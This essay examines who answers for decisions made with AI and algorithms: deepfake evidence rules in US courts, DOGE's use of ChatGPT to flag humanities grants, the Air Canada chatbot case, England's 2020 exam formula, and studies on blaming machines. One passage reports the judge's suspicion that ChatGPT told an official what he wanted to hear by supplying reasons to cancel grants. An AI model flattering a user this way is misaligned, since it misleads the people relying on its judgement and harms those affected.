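To have a recording admitted in federal court, the party offering it (the "proponent") must meet Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what the party says it is. This is a low bar, and the testimony of someone who was there, or who knows the speaker's voice, is usually enough. Some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records, need no witness under Rule 902. The other side can still tell the jury that an admitted item is fake.

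A judge who thinks a recording is only 40% likely to be genuine should still admit it if she accepts that a reasonable juror could put the figure at 60%, because she is deciding what a jury could find. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, law professor Rebecca Delfino argues that judges should instead decide for themselves whether evidence is authentic, because studies are beginning to show that jurors can't really detect deepfakes. She says the committee that drafts the federal rules of evidence dismissed her proposal "out of hand".

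The party offering a recording has to meet only a low standard to show that it is real, so an opponent who says only that it might be fake has a hard time challenging it. Judges can also stop lawyers from suggesting this to a jury without any basis. A draft note in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman (2026), cites two examples. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a defendant wanted to show jurors how easy it is to fake a text message. An appeals court upheld the trial judge's refusal because the defence had not tried to connect the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury, with no evidence, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". The defendant won, and the judge then overturned the result.

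*Lee* also shows the risk of such claims, because the jury had found for the side that made the baseless one, although nobody can know whether the claim was the reason. Daily Journal's *Deepfake defense emergence needs ethical oversight* argues that lawyers' duty to fight hard for their clients tempts them to cast doubt on evidence they know is genuine, and that the law has no clear penalty for doing so. If a judge overturns the verdict, the lawyer's client loses the win, but the other side still has to go through a second trial.

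A politician who calls a recording fake at a press conference has much less to fear than a litigant who does so in court. Reporters cannot make the politician repeat the claim under oath or hand over his phone. In a lawsuit, the other side can ask for the original file and its metadata, which shows when and how a device made the recording. Each side can also hire experts and question the other's. A claim that would have survived for weeks in the news may be discredited much sooner in court.

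### When the evidence really is fake

A court that dismissed every deepfake claim would sometimes accept forged evidence. In March 2025, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, asked the judge to rule in their favour without a trial. They had no lawyer, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had made or altered nine of their exhibits.

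Two of the exhibits were videos that supposedly showed a witness named Geri Haas. Her face hardly moved, the footage looped, and her mouth did not match her words. Judge Kolakowski could compare them with a third video of Haas, which seemed to show a real conversation. EDRM, which quotes the ruling, reports that at a hearing in June one of the plaintiffs, Maridol Mendones, mentioned that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. Kolakowski ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not dismiss the case. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) reports that she dismissed it on 9 September as punishment for submitting deepfakes. In November she refused to reconsider, according to TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

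Kolakowski caught these fakes partly because they were crude. A judge might not notice a better fake, and a friend of the supposed witness could sincerely testify that the face and voice were the witness's.

*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a federal case in Texas in which an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material convincing enough to get someone indicted. Prosecutors later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstructing justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI.

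### The draft rule on suspected deepfakes

The federal committee has drafted an addition to Rule 901, known as 901(c), that tries to deal with both false alarms and real forgeries. It has two steps:

1. A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item, wholly or in part, must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. Merely calling it a deepfake does not entitle the party to an inquiry.
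2. If the party manages that, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Otherwise the jury never sees it.

In the earlier example, the judge who thought a recording 40% likely to be genuine would have to exclude it once the other side had passed the first step. According to the draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge would not ordinarily be enough at the second step, since a good fake can deceive that witness too. The challenger would normally have to give notice before trial. If the judge admits the item, the challenger can still dispute it before the jury.

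Tesla's argument would have failed at the first step, because its lawyers offered only the general fact that deepfakes of Musk exist. The outcome is less clear for a tenant who cannot afford a forensic expert and whose landlord produces a cloned voicemail in which she seems to threaten him. Her sworn denial ought to count as evidence of fabrication, because she risks a perjury charge if she is lying. Tesla's lawyers did not ask Musk to take that risk. The draft does not say whether a denial alone would be enough.

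Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested listing in the note some facts that could support a challenge. Brinsa reports that they include odd or missing metadata, unexplained edits, a missing original file, gaps in the record of who held the file, and independent evidence that contradicts it. The tenant wouldn't need an expert to point out that the landlord has only a copy, or that her phone records show no call. But Brinsa observes that most of the items on Capra's list concern a file's history rather than what people can see or hear in it, and that someone else often holds the records of that history. The tenant may need the landlord's phone or a telephone company's records, and getting them takes time and usually a lawyer.

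The second step could also hurt people with genuine recordings. A wealthy defendant could pay an expert to find enough oddities in a plaintiff's video to pass the first step, and the plaintiff would then need an expert of her own. Federal judges can appoint a neutral expert, but in most civil cases the parties have to pay for that expert too. The draft would be fairer if judges made the first step hard enough that hiring an expert didn't guarantee passing it.

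The committee is keeping the draft in reserve because it has seen so few disputes. Early in 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 said that someone had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording in their court as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it happen once. The survey counted challenges, so it would have missed any fakes that nobody questioned. It also left out state courts, where both *Huang* and *Mendones* were heard. One Virginia state judge has described family cases as a hotbed of fabricated images.

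At an expert panel in Boston in October, Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, told the committee that she did not believe there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. She may be right, and she was warning judges against relying too much on detectors. But a lawyer like Reffitt's could now quote an OpenAI lawyer to a jury. The judge would have to insist, as in *Peterson*, on some connection between her statement and the image in the case.

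### Machine output as evidence

The committee's other proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine. Rule 702 already requires an expert who relies on an AI program to show that her methods are reliable, but a party can avoid that test by not calling an expert. For example, a technician who only ran a facial recognition program could report the match without knowing how the program works. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin thinks the existing rules can cope with forgeries, including those made with AI, and that the real gap is in how they handle testimony like the officer's.

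Rule 707 would hold machine output to the reliability test used for expert testimony. The committee published a version for comment in August 2025. Some critics thought it premature, while the American Civil Liberties Union said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover only AI and to require an expert in all but exceptional cases. Under the revised note, judges should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, unless an expert can show through testing that the system rarely errs.

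By December 2026 neither 901(c) nor 707 was in force. The committee had not approved 901(c) even for public comment, and it would have to publish the rewritten 707 again before adopting it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that 707 could not take effect for more than three years. That may be optimistic, since Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

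## The US humanities grants cut with ChatGPT

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and archives. Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office that Trump created that January, had used ChatGPT to help pick out many of the grants. In the dispute that followed, judges had to decide who is responsible when an official acts on a machine's output.

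The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS), two other scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and several grantees sued. On 7 May 2026 Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled in their favour. Her 143-page opinion, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), draws on e-mails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony, so it describes the officials' steps in unusual detail.

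### From a short description to a cancelled grant

Normally, outside experts, NEH staff and a council of private citizens assess each application before the agency's chair decides. The agency almost never cancels a grant. Adam Wolfson, a senior official, could remember only "a couple" of cancellations in about twenty years, and in the ones he described, the grantees had broken the terms of their grants.

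In January 2025 Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. NEH staff went through the grants awarded since Joe Biden took office in 2021 and rated each one's connection with DEI and related subjects as high, medium, low or not applicable.

DOGE then sent in Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, who had no experience of government or of awarding grants. Before he first met NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "gay" and "melting pot", and had sorted the results under the headings "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On 13 March, Wolfson sent the two men the staff's ratings. Fox then looked for reasons to cancel the grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" as well.

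Fox gave ChatGPT each project's short description from the spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and explain its answer in under 120 characters, or about twenty words. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes another instruction, not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description". McMahon's opinion includes answers containing both phrases, so either ChatGPT did not follow the instruction or Fox did not always include it.

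Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he didn't know how ChatGPT understood the term. The words "at all" also meant that even a slight connection to DEI was enough for a "yes". A museum that describes a planned exhibition as "inclusive" has some relation to inclusion, so "yes" is a defensible answer to Fox's question, but it doesn't show whether the exhibition promotes a political programme. Someone who read the application could have judged that, but neither Fox nor Cavanaugh read any applications or looked at the projects' websites.

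Fox copied ChatGPT's explanations word for word into a spreadsheet column headed "DEI Rationale", combined them with the staff's ratings, and sent the list to Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman. McDonald did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. On 1 April he told Fox he should spare any grant whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the suggestion.

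DOGE staff wrote the cancellation letters, and Fox sent them from an address outside NEH, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. One version told grantees that their grants no longer served the agency's "needs and priorities" and that NEH was redirecting its money to further the president's agenda. That version did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. DOGE's lists of grants to cancel had about 1,477 entries. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, many of them for archives such as the papers of George Washington and Thomas Jefferson.

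### What ChatGPT flagged

McMahon gives many examples of projects that ChatGPT linked to DEI for no good reason.

| Project | ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| A whaling museum's new pavilion for a whale skeleton | It would create an "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| Repairs to a Dutch colonial house in Albany, New York | They would celebrate Dutch colonial architecture and culture |
| An edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome | It would help people understand Roman history and law |
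| Digital copies of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979 | They would share "valuable cultural heritage" |
| A history of the plastics industry's influence on building codes | The industry had persuaded city officials to favour plastics |

The whaling museum had at least used the word "inclusive". The explanation for the plastics project only summarises the project and adds the tag "#DEI", without giving an argument.

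McMahon suspects that ChatGPT inferred from Fox's repeated requests that he wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them to please him. Chatbots do tend to tell users what they seem to want to hear, but the prompt did not mention cancelling anything, and ChatGPT sometimes answered no. It answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which veterans and other West Texans would discuss war literature, on the grounds that it "focuses on veterans". The prompt's undefined term and the words "at all" could explain many of the false positives even if ChatGPT was not trying to please Fox.

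Some of the flags were arguably correct. ChatGPT flagged a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which white attackers killed dozens of Black people in Louisiana in 1873, because the event had affected Black civil rights. Many people would agree that the film relates to DEI in some way. Fox defended that answer under oath and also testified that a film about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust was "inherently related to DEI".

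The case against the government did not depend on the absurd examples, though they got much of the attention. If ChatGPT had made no mistakes, Fox would have spared the whale skeleton and Roman law projects and more accurately identified the work the administration disliked. McMahon held that the labels' accuracy made no difference, because officials had cancelled grants for the ideas they thought the projects expressed.

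### "ChatGPT's doing"

The First Amendment to the US Constitution generally stops the government from taking away a benefit because it dislikes the recipient's opinions. Such a case therefore depends on the reason for the decision. A computer program has no political opinions to enforce, so the government would have had a useful defence if it could attribute the choice of grants to ChatGPT.

According to McMahon, the government suggested that "any viewpoint-based classification was ChatGPT's doing, rather than the Government's". In the passages she quotes from its brief, the government makes a milder claim, that Fox used ChatGPT only to bring out the context in the grant descriptions and to "inform DEI rationale". Fox himself called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". These descriptions nearly contradict the suggestion that ChatGPT made the choice, because if it was only a minor aid,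 then Fox did the classifying.

The government had also admitted, while arguing about lost messages in the same case, that officials explicitly identified grants for termination because of their perceived relation to DEI. The claim about AI was partly true, since ChatGPT did write many of the explanations. But it could not excuse anyone, because the officials had decided to cancel grants related to DEI before they asked ChatGPT which grants those were.

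McMahon compared the argument to "The devil made me do it," the catchphrase that the comedian Flip Wilson's character Geraldine Jones used to excuse her behaviour. She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and pointed out that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. She wrote that lawyers who file briefs citing cases invented by AI could blame ChatGPT too, but most have accepted their punishment.

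She also relied on the fact that neither Fox nor the government could name any grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT. Later in the opinion, she wrote that the government could not escape liability by "scapegoating ChatGPT", because officials who adopt an AI program's classifications in an official decision make them the government's own.

This case differs from the usual pattern of agency laundering, in which an official presents the program as a neutral judge from the start. Fox did not even tell the head of the agency about ChatGPT, and government lawyers raised it as a defence only after the other side had found out. Fox probably used ChatGPT just to save time. He had more than a thousand descriptions to get through, and Cavanaugh testified that DOGE tried to act quickly so that government employees could not stall. The evidence doesn't suggest that Fox used ChatGPT to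 have something to blame.

### The other grounds, and the appeal

McMahon would have struck down the cancellations even if nobody had used AI. Congress gave authority over NEH's grants to the agency's chair and gave DOGE none, so Fox and Cavanaugh would have had no power to cancel the grants even if they had read every application in full.

She also found that officials had targeted grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, which penalised people for a supposed political association. This finding covers the grants that nobody had labelled as DEI. By her count, officials cut 1,057 grants solely because of the DEI label.

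A further ground was unlawful discrimination by race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics. The evidence included hundreds of ChatGPT explanations that gave a project's focus on a particular group as the reason for flagging it. The search terms Fox had drawn up himself also singled out projects for their focus on particular groups. McMahon held that using ChatGPT gave officials no defence, but she did not hold that they may never use it to review grants.

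The ruling requires the government to withdraw the cancellation notices, though not to pay the grants immediately. The government appealed. ACLS told grantees that officials still had to comply during the appeal, and urged grantees to file their paperwork before the 13 July deadline. The political scientist John Vile writes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an entry dated 30 June, that NEH had begun restoring grants. The associations have a separate appeal about NEH offices and programmes that the government closed. The court was due to hear it on 29 May, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026).

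The appeal judges may not need to discuss ChatGPT. The government's first defence was that this was a contract dispute and belonged in the Court of Federal Claims instead. If the judges agree, they can overturn the ruling without considering who made the classifications. They could also uphold it solely because DOGE lacked authority.

Vile thinks McMahon's comparison with Geraldine Jones could set a precedent for other AI cases. Other judges may well find it persuasive, but a ruling by a federal trial judge does not bind them.

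### An airline and its chatbot

A small-claims tribunal in Canada had rejected a similar excuse two years earlier, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused his claim because it did not allow claims after the flight, as another page of its website explained.

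The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

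Air Canada's argument would have been weak even without a chatbot. A company is usually liable for what its staff tell customers in the course of their work, so comparing the chatbot to an agent made the airline's position worse.

Both decisions apply the old principle that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its use. But in the case Rivers decided, Air Canada had much less to do with the chatbot's words than Fox, who had ChatGPT's explanations in front of him and copied them. Probably no one at Air Canada saw the chatbot's answer before Moffatt did, and the airline certainly didn't want it to misstate the policy. That didn't matter, because Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation. He had to show that Air Canada failed to take reasonable care to give customers accurate information and that he relied on what it told him, but not that anyone at the airline had a bad motive.

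Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. Moffatt won even though nobody established who had built the chatbot or why it gave a wrong answer. However, *Moffatt* is a small-claims tribunal decision, so it does not bind other courts.

### When a vendor sets the criterion

Fox wrote the question himself. Many agencies instead buy a finished product whose makers have already decided what it should look for.

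Suppose an agency buys a program that scores research projects from 0 to 100 for "public value", and cancels every grant that scores below 40. The vendor keeps the formula secret, and the word "Black" appears nowhere in the program's output. But projects on Black history score badly, perhaps because the vendor trained the program on older funding decisions that neglected such projects.

The agency did not write a prompt or define public value, so part of McMahon's reasoning would not apply. Her broader statement that officials are responsible for the classifications they adopt would still apply. A court could hold the agency responsible for the scores, as McMahon held DOGE responsible for ChatGPT's explanations.

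But that would not be enough to win the case. Under the US Constitution, a rule that does not mention race but harms one racial group more than others is generally unlawful only if officials intended the harm. The NEH plaintiffs didn't have to prove a hidden motive, because Fox's search terms and spreadsheets explicitly classified projects by race. The officials in the imaginary agency could truthfully say that they didn't know how the program treated Black history. The vendor might say the same, and then there would be no unlawful intent behind the harmful decision.

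The officials' ignorance would be harder to believe if they kept using the program after someone had shown them the pattern. A court might also ask whether the agency can rationally explain its decisions, as US administrative law requires. An official who says "the score was 38" but cannot say what the score measures has not explained much. The NEH plaintiffs also made claims under that law, but McMahon did not decide them, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear them.

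A customer in Moffatt's position has an easier time, because a company is responsible for its website no matter who supplied the software. Whether the company can then recover its losses from the supplier depends on their contract, and *Moffatt* did not address that question.

### When nobody can reconstruct the decision

The NEH plaintiffs nearly had to argue their case without knowing that ChatGPT had been used. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, and none mentioned keyword searches or AI. McMahon found that this record had been misrepresented to the court as complete. She ordered a proper search, which produced about 3,700 more documents. According to ACLS (2026), the associations included papers describing the ChatGPT process in a court filing on 6 March 2026, eleven months after the cancellations.

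The plaintiffs were lucky that Fox kept the descriptions, ChatGPT's answers and the resulting labels side by side in spreadsheets, so lawyers could ask him about individual rows under oath. If he had typed each description into a chat window, deleted the conversation and written down only "cancel", nobody could have recovered the reasons. Asking ChatGPT again later would not have shown what it originally answered, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, and its maker may have changed the model since.

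Some evidence was lost because Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The associations asked McMahon to penalise the government for the loss. She refused because they had won without the messages and had not shown that the officials meant to keep evidence from them. Poor record-keeping, or even knowingly using an app that deletes messages, is not enough for the most severe penalties, such as telling a jury to assume that the missing messages were damaging. In a case with less surviving evidence, the same standard could lead to a ruling for the government.

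An official who keeps no notes may therefore be safer than one who, like Fox, saves everything. Under administrative law, courts can partly remedy this by refusing to uphold a decision if the agency cannot produce the reasons it had at the time. But they often just send the matter back to the agency, which can make the same decision again and document it better.

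## England's exam formula and the blaming of machines

The method behind England's flawed exam grades in August 2020 was public from results day, when Ofqual, the exams regulator, described it in a report of more than 300 pages. Thirteen days later, the prime minister, Boris Johnson, still blamed the grades on a "mutant algorithm".

The dispute was mainly about A-levels, the exams that most English pupils take at 18 to get into university. Grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. In March 2020 the government closed schools because of Covid-19 and cancelled the summer exams. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then formally directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to use schools' judgements of their pupils, but to ensure as far as possible that "the distribution of grades follows a similar profile to that in previous years" (Williamson, 2020, *Letter from Secretary of State for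 Education to Sally Collier*).

He had a good reason for the second instruction. Past research suggested that about a third of teachers' estimates are too high and only a sixth too low. If Ofqual had accepted the grades teachers submitted in 2020, the share of A* grades would have jumped from 7.7% to 13.9%. That would have been unfair to pupils in other years and to 2020 pupils whose teachers had been strict.

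### How the formula worked

In each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got and the pupil's rank in the class. Ofqual believed that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting grades, so it used the ranking and ignored the grade in all but the smallest classes.

Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), sets out the calculation. For each A-level subject at each school, the exam boards did the following:

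1. They worked out what share of the school's pupils had reached each grade or better over the previous three years.
2. They estimated whether this year's pupils were stronger than earlier ones, using their results in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. National data showed how pupils with similar GCSE results usually did in the subject, which gave one prediction for this year's class and another for the earlier classes.
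3. They added the difference between the two predictions to the school's past results, but scaled it down if some pupils had no GCSE record.
4. They went down the teachers' ranking and handed out grades until the shares matched.

For each grade, the predicted share of pupils reaching it or better was

P = c + r(q − p),

where c is the school's past share, q is the national prediction for this year's pupils, p is the same prediction for earlier pupils, and r is the proportion of pupils with GCSE records (the lower of the figures for this year and the past).

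Suppose a school enters ten pupils for chemistry. It entered 30 over the previous three years, and none of them got an A or A*. Amira is the best chemist the school has ever had, and her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*. Her class did a little better at GCSE than earlier ones, and 90% of the pupils have GCSE records. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Grade or better | Past share (c) | Prediction for past pupils (p) | Prediction for this year (q) | Result (P) | Pupils out of ten |
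|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 0% | 1% | 2% | 0.9% | 0 |
| A | 0% | 5% | 9% | 3.6% | 0 |
| B | 20% | 22% | 30% | 27.2% | 3 |
| C | 60% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 7 |
| D | 90% | 80% | 85% | 94.5% | 9 |

The school's share of A grades comes to 3.6%, or about a third of one pupil, which rounds down to zero. Amira is ranked first, but with no A available she gets a B, two grades below what her teachers expected. The pupil ranked tenth and last gets an E, whatever the teachers thought.

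If the teachers had expected one A*, three Bs, four Cs and two Ds, the formula would have lowered four of the ten grades and left six unchanged.

Amira's grade could still rise in a final step. The exam boards placed every pupil on a scale with 100 points to each grade, then adjusted the national grade boundaries to bring the overall results to the intended level. Amira would be 94 points up the B range, so she would get an A if the boundary fell by six points. That would depend on national totals, not on anything she had done.

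### The exception for small classes

A school's past results are a poor guide to how a class of three will do, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the current year's entry and the total entry over the past years, an average that stays close to the smaller number. Exam boards used only the teachers' grades when this figure was below 5, only the formula's grades when it was above 15, and a blend of the two in between.

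For Amira's school, with ten pupils this year and 30 before, the harmonic mean is exactly 15, so her teachers' A* gets no weight. If her school instead entered four chemistry pupils a year, the harmonic mean of 4 and 12 would be 6, so the teachers' grades would get 90% of the weight and she would keep her A*.

This exception helped pupils in some subjects much more than in others. About 69% of schools and colleges entering pupils for music had a group small enough for the teachers' grades to stand, compared with 9% for mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 percentage points from 2019 in music and by 0.8 in mathematics.

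It also helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020) records a hearing in September 2020 at which the MP Tom Hunt complained that top grades had risen significantly in private schools but not in comprehensives. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, replied that the formula had reduced private schools' advantage. Both statements can be true, because Taylor was comparing the results with the grades teachers had submitted, which would have favoured private schools even more.

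### The results and the reversal

Pupils learned their grades on 13 August. The formula had lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by a single grade, but 3.5% of all grades, or about 25,000, fell by two or more. The national results were still slightly better than in 2019.

Taylor explained to the committee why pupils found this intolerable. If 1,000 pupils each have an 80% chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them will have a bad day in the exam and get a B. The formula had to produce roughly the same number of Bs without an exam. Even if that number was accurate, the grades could be indefensible to the pupils who received them, because they reasonably thought of themselves as A-grade pupils and had had no chance to prove it.

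A crowd of teenagers in Westminster chanted obscenities about the algorithm, according to the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts*, and on 17 August Williamson gave way. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that each pupil received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one.

### Nothing had mutated

On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire, "I'm afraid your grades were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm" (Whittaker, *Boris Johnson claims exams fiasco has been ‘sorted out’*). The word "mutant" implies a change that nobody planned. A week later an MP asked Ofqual when the algorithm had mutated, and Ofqual's research director, Michelle Meadows, answered that she did not believe it ever had.

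She was right. The formula was a set of averages and subtractions that anyone could work out with a spreadsheet. It involved no AI and did not learn or alter itself. Ofqual had tested 11 or 12 versions before choosing this one, and knew that it would fail some able pupils at schools with poor past results. Meadows said that before the results came out, about 0.2% of them looked anomalous, and Ofqual expected appeals to correct them.

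But the Office for Statistics Regulation, the UK's statistics watchdog, notes in its review of the affair, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, that people use "algorithm" interchangeably with "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence". Years of warnings about opaque, unpredictable software had made it easy to talk about a table of past results as though it were dangerous and beyond its makers' control. Protesters had also chanted against the algorithm, so Johnson was partly repeating his critics.

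The committee's hearing shows that Ofqual first advised ministers to hold exams with social distancing. Its second choice was to delay them, and its last was to use calculated grades. Williamson then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual further and required the results to resemble those of earlier years. Ofqual designed a formula to meet that requirement.

Ministers also knew the risks. Ofqual advised in writing on 16 March that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for all pupils would be challenging, if not impossible. On 7 August, six days before the results, it briefed Johnson's office on the danger to exceptional pupils and to schools that were improving. This is strong evidence that the formula did not surprise the government, though it does not show that Johnson read the briefing himself.

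Ofqual shared the responsibility, because it could have refused a direction that conflicted with its legal duties, one of which is to maintain public confidence in grades. The committee's chair, Robert Halfon, summed up Ofqual's written statement as "Not me, guv". Taylor accepted that Ofqual had decided how to design the formula. He apologised, but also argued that the mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept such a system.

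Taylor insisted that a better algorithm would not have saved the policy, and the evidence mostly supports him. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each used a different model, and all three also had to return to teachers' grades. Taylor said Scotland's model had given more weight to teachers' judgements. A different formula might have spared Amira, but it would have disappointed somebody else who had never sat the exam. Ministers made the most important decision, which was to give individual grades by prediction at all.

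### Who left and who stayed

Sally Collier, Ofqual's chief regulator, resigned the day before Johnson's speech. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, lost his job on the day of the speech. PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020) describes him as the second civil servant to lose their post over the fiasco. Williamson faced calls to quit but stayed, and he denied forcing Collier out, according to The London Economic. In FE News' *Permanent Secretary Jonathan Slater will leave his post*, Labour's education spokeswoman, Kate Green, said civil servants had repeatedly "taken the fall" for ministers.

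Collier and Slater were not quite moral crumple zones, since both had held real authority, and Collier had run the body that designed the formula. But the minister who had set its goal was still in his post the following January, when he told Parliament that this time the government would trust "teachers rather than algorithms".

It is hard to show that the phrase "mutant algorithm" helped Johnson or Williamson. The government had already reversed the policy, and a prime minister can keep a loyal minister without any excuse. Kevin Courtney, who led the largest teachers' union, called the remark "brazen" and said Johnson was shrugging off a disaster his own government had created. If the algorithm had mutated, ministers would have had a partial excuse, because they can't foresee every malfunction. But the claim was false, and it was easy to refute because Ofqual had published the method.

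### Do people blame machines less?

Researchers can test whether such excuses work in general by telling different groups of people about the same harm and changing only who or what caused it.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) ran a laboratory experiment on how people punish decision-makers who delegate a task to someone or something that then causes harm. They compared delegating to another person with delegating to a machine. Their results suggest that delegating to a machine makes it easier to escape punishment. This is close to what critics of agency laundering fear, since the person who delegated had the same choice in both cases.

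However, a draft of *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) cites an earlier experiment in which Gogoll and Uhl found a strong aversion to handing moral decisions to algorithms. An official who automates a painful decision might therefore be criticized for doing so, even if people are more lenient about the harm that follows.

The largest body of evidence concerns unlawful discrimination in hiring. Bigman and his colleagues report in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* that people are less outraged when an algorithm treats women unfairly than when a human recruiter does. Gaskell writes in *We're More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms* that the research consisted of eight experiments with more than 3,900 participants in the United States, Canada and Norway.

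The researchers' proposed explanation is that people get angry at prejudice, and a machine does not seem to have any. Consistent with this, participants were angrier about a biased hiring algorithm if they learned that male programmers had created it at a company with a reputation for sexism, because they could then see a human motive behind it.

In an experiment with more than 150 technology workers in Norway, even those who said they knew more about AI were less outraged by discrimination when it came from an algorithm.

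The most worrying result for accountability is that participants were less likely to find a company legally liable when its algorithm had discriminated than when an employee had. If jurors reason this way, automating a biased process could protect a company in court as well as in the newspapers, even though the company chose and used the algorithm. Companies also got less credit when an algorithm, rather than their staff, reduced inequality between men and women.

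Bigman also co-wrote a conference poster with contrary results, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022). In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who committed the same discriminatory act. This contradicts the explanation for the outrage gap, and it is unclear why the results differ. The wording of the questions may matter, or publicity about biased software may have taught people to suspect it. If publicity is the reason, warnings about algorithms would have weakened this excuse.

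It also matters whether someone hands a decision to a machine or only takes its advice. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants punished a selfish decision more leniently if the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and more harshly if the decision-maker had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from an AI or a person made no difference to the punishment. If anything, participants thought selfish decision-makers were more responsible when they had followed an AI.

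So the excuse "I was advised to do it" seems to reduce blame a little, whoever gave the advice, and it works no better when the adviser was a computer. An official who reads an algorithm's recommendation and then signs the decision would therefore probably get little protection from blame. The experiment by Feier and colleagues suggests that people might judge the official somewhat more leniently if the program made the decision automatically.

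These participants judged strangers they had read about or met, not a real minister. They had no party loyalties at stake and usually heard one clear account of what had happened. In the exam dispute, journalists and MPs kept pointing out that ministers had asked for the formula. An excuse that wins some leniency in a laboratory may win very little once an opponent can answer it. But a government's supporters may be glad of any reason to forgive it.

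### Delegating in order to cheat

People may also behave worse when they can delegate the wrongdoing to a machine. An earlier review, *Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals*, describes research on how people weigh the gains from an unethical act against risks such as legal punishment. If delegation lowers those risks, or just makes cheating feel less like cheating, more people are likely to cheat.

In 2025 the journal *Nature* published experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues on delegating tasks to machines, which the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* summarises. People cheated more when they delegated a task to a machine, whether or not they had chosen to delegate it. More than 80% cheated when they only had to set a goal for the machine, and far fewer did when they had to spell out rules for it to follow.

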